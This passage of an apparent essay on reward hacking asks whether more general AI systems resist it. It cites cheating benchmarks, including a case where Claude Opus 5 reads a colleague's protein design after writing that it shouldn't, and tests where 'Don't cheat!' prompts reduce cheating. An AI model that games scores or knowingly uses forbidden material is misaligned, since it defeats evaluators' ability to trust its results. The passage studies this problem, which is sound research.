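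Another cause is *stronger search*, as better systems find more ways to score. The boat could only move around a lagoon, whereas the agents in July could divide the work among hundreds of copies and reach outside companies. Greater generality should make this worse, since it is partly the ability to use knowledge from anywhere to get something done. Shah said in 2019 that trained systems mostly carry out habits that tend to earn rewards, without working out what would earn the most. That describes the boat well, but the agents in ExploitGym reasoned at length about how they would be scored.

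The remaining explanation is that a model knows what was intended and ignores it. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission and wrote that it shouldn't look at it, because using someone else's work would misrepresent its own abilities. It then read the file. A better understanding of the task could not have helped, because the model had already correctly concluded that it shouldn't look.

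Generality should correct a different fault, not knowing what the designers intended, and to a large extent it has. Current models rarely mistake a high score for a good race, as the boat did. The evidence from these ten years therefore supports the mildest form of the resistance claim, that a general learner wouldn't misread its instructions, fairly well. But reward hacking continued even as models' understanding improved, which suggests that misunderstanding was never its only cause.

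A model that acts against its maker's intention may still give it some weight. When Phan and colleagues told agents "Don't cheat!" or asked them to do their own work, cheating often fell substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, told IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes manage the problem effectively. The instructions teach the model nothing about the task, so they probably work by making it give more weight to its maker's wishes relative to the score. Training could do that more permanently. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are both capable enough to know what cheating is, so the gap between them may reflect how much effort their developers put into such training.
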